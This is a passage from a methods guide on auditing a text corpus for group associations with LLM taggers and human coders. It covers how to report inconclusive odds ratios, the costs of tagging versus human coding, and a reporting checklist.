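> The audit detected no association between Norwegians and fraud (corrected odds ratio 0.98, 95% interval 0.71 to 1.36). An odds ratio of 1.5 or more is therefore unlikely, but the audit does not rule out a weaker association or one with other kinds of dishonesty.

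"No association was found" would be shorter, but readers would not learn how large an association the audit could have missed.

In the third case, the taggers disagree. One model's tags give an odds ratio of 3.0 and the other's give 1.2, because the first model counts aggressive tax planning as fraud. The human codes usually settle such a dispute, but here the coders are unsure about too many responses. Of the 400 flagged responses about Norwegians, they find clear fraud in 110 and can't decide about another 120. In the sample of 300 flagged responses about other nationalities, they find clear fraud in 180 and can't decide about 40.

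*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends treating a text as ambiguous whenever another reading is defensible. Calling too many texts ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary, while calling too few ambiguous can make it too narrow. The lowest possible odds ratio, 1.1, counts the doubtful responses about Norwegians as free of fraud and those about others as fraud. The highest, 2.5, does the opposite. The report would say:

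The result is inconclusive. The two taggers gave odds ratios of 3.0 and 1.2, and people could not decide how to classify 30% of the flagged responses about Norwegians. The corrected odds ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.5, even before allowing for sampling error.

The auditor could then decide whether tax planning counts as fraud and recode the disputed responses. The auditor should note in the report that this decision came after the first result.

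### Hours and costs

Human work accounts for nearly all the cost. Suppose an average pair has 700 tokens, the codebook adds 800 to each call, and a tagger's answer takes 20. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, with half off for batch processing. CostBench, a price tracker, listed the same prices and batch discount for GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. Each model can tag the million pairs for about $80. The free tags for the exploratory search need about 1,000 input and 150 output tokens per pair, which adds about $90.

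For the human work, assume that a person needs two minutes per pair:

| Task | Pairs coded, counting each coder | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 400 | 13 |
| Reliability test | 800 | 27 |
| Reference sample, with 300 pairs coded twice | 2,300 | 77 |
| Reading the ten leads | 400 | 13 |
| Codebook and plan | – | 20 |
| Planted associations | – | 15 |
| Analysis and report | – | 35 |
| Total | 3,900 | 200 |

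At $40 an hour, people's time costs $8,000, while the models cost about $250. If the pairs averaged 5,000 tokens, as they might in data with long chains of reasoning, the models would cost only about $900, but people would need far longer than two minutes per pair. Tagging only the 60,000 relevant pairs would save most of the $160 spent on the two taggers, which is hardly worth the effort. Using a smaller reference sample would save much more but would widen the interval on which the decision depends.

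### A reporting checklist

Some of the items below come from GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues, who kept an item only if more than two-thirds of a panel of 80 experts voted for it. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) adds that researchers should explain how they arrived at the final prompt, though it concedes that this can't prevent anyone from choosing a prompt for the results it gives. The remaining items are specific to corpus audits.

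- The version of the corpus, the unit, the sampling frame and the comparison group
- The codebook that people used and the prompt that the models received, with a log of changes to both
- Each model's exact version, dates of use, settings and number of runs, and the treatment of invalid answers
- Every combination of model and prompt that anyone tried, with its results
- For each code, the number of units coded twice, alpha and positive agreement
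- The number of pairs in each tag combination, the number that people coded and the weights
- The result from each tagger, the corrected result and its interval
- The threshold for action, the date when the auditor fixed it and any departures from the plan
- Which findings are confirmatory and which are exploratory, with the number of tag pairs searched
- The number, strength and source of planted associations, and how many the search recovered
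- The human codes, machine tags and analysis code, or the reason for withholding them
- Who paid for the audit, and any ties between the auditors and the developer or the makers of the taggers
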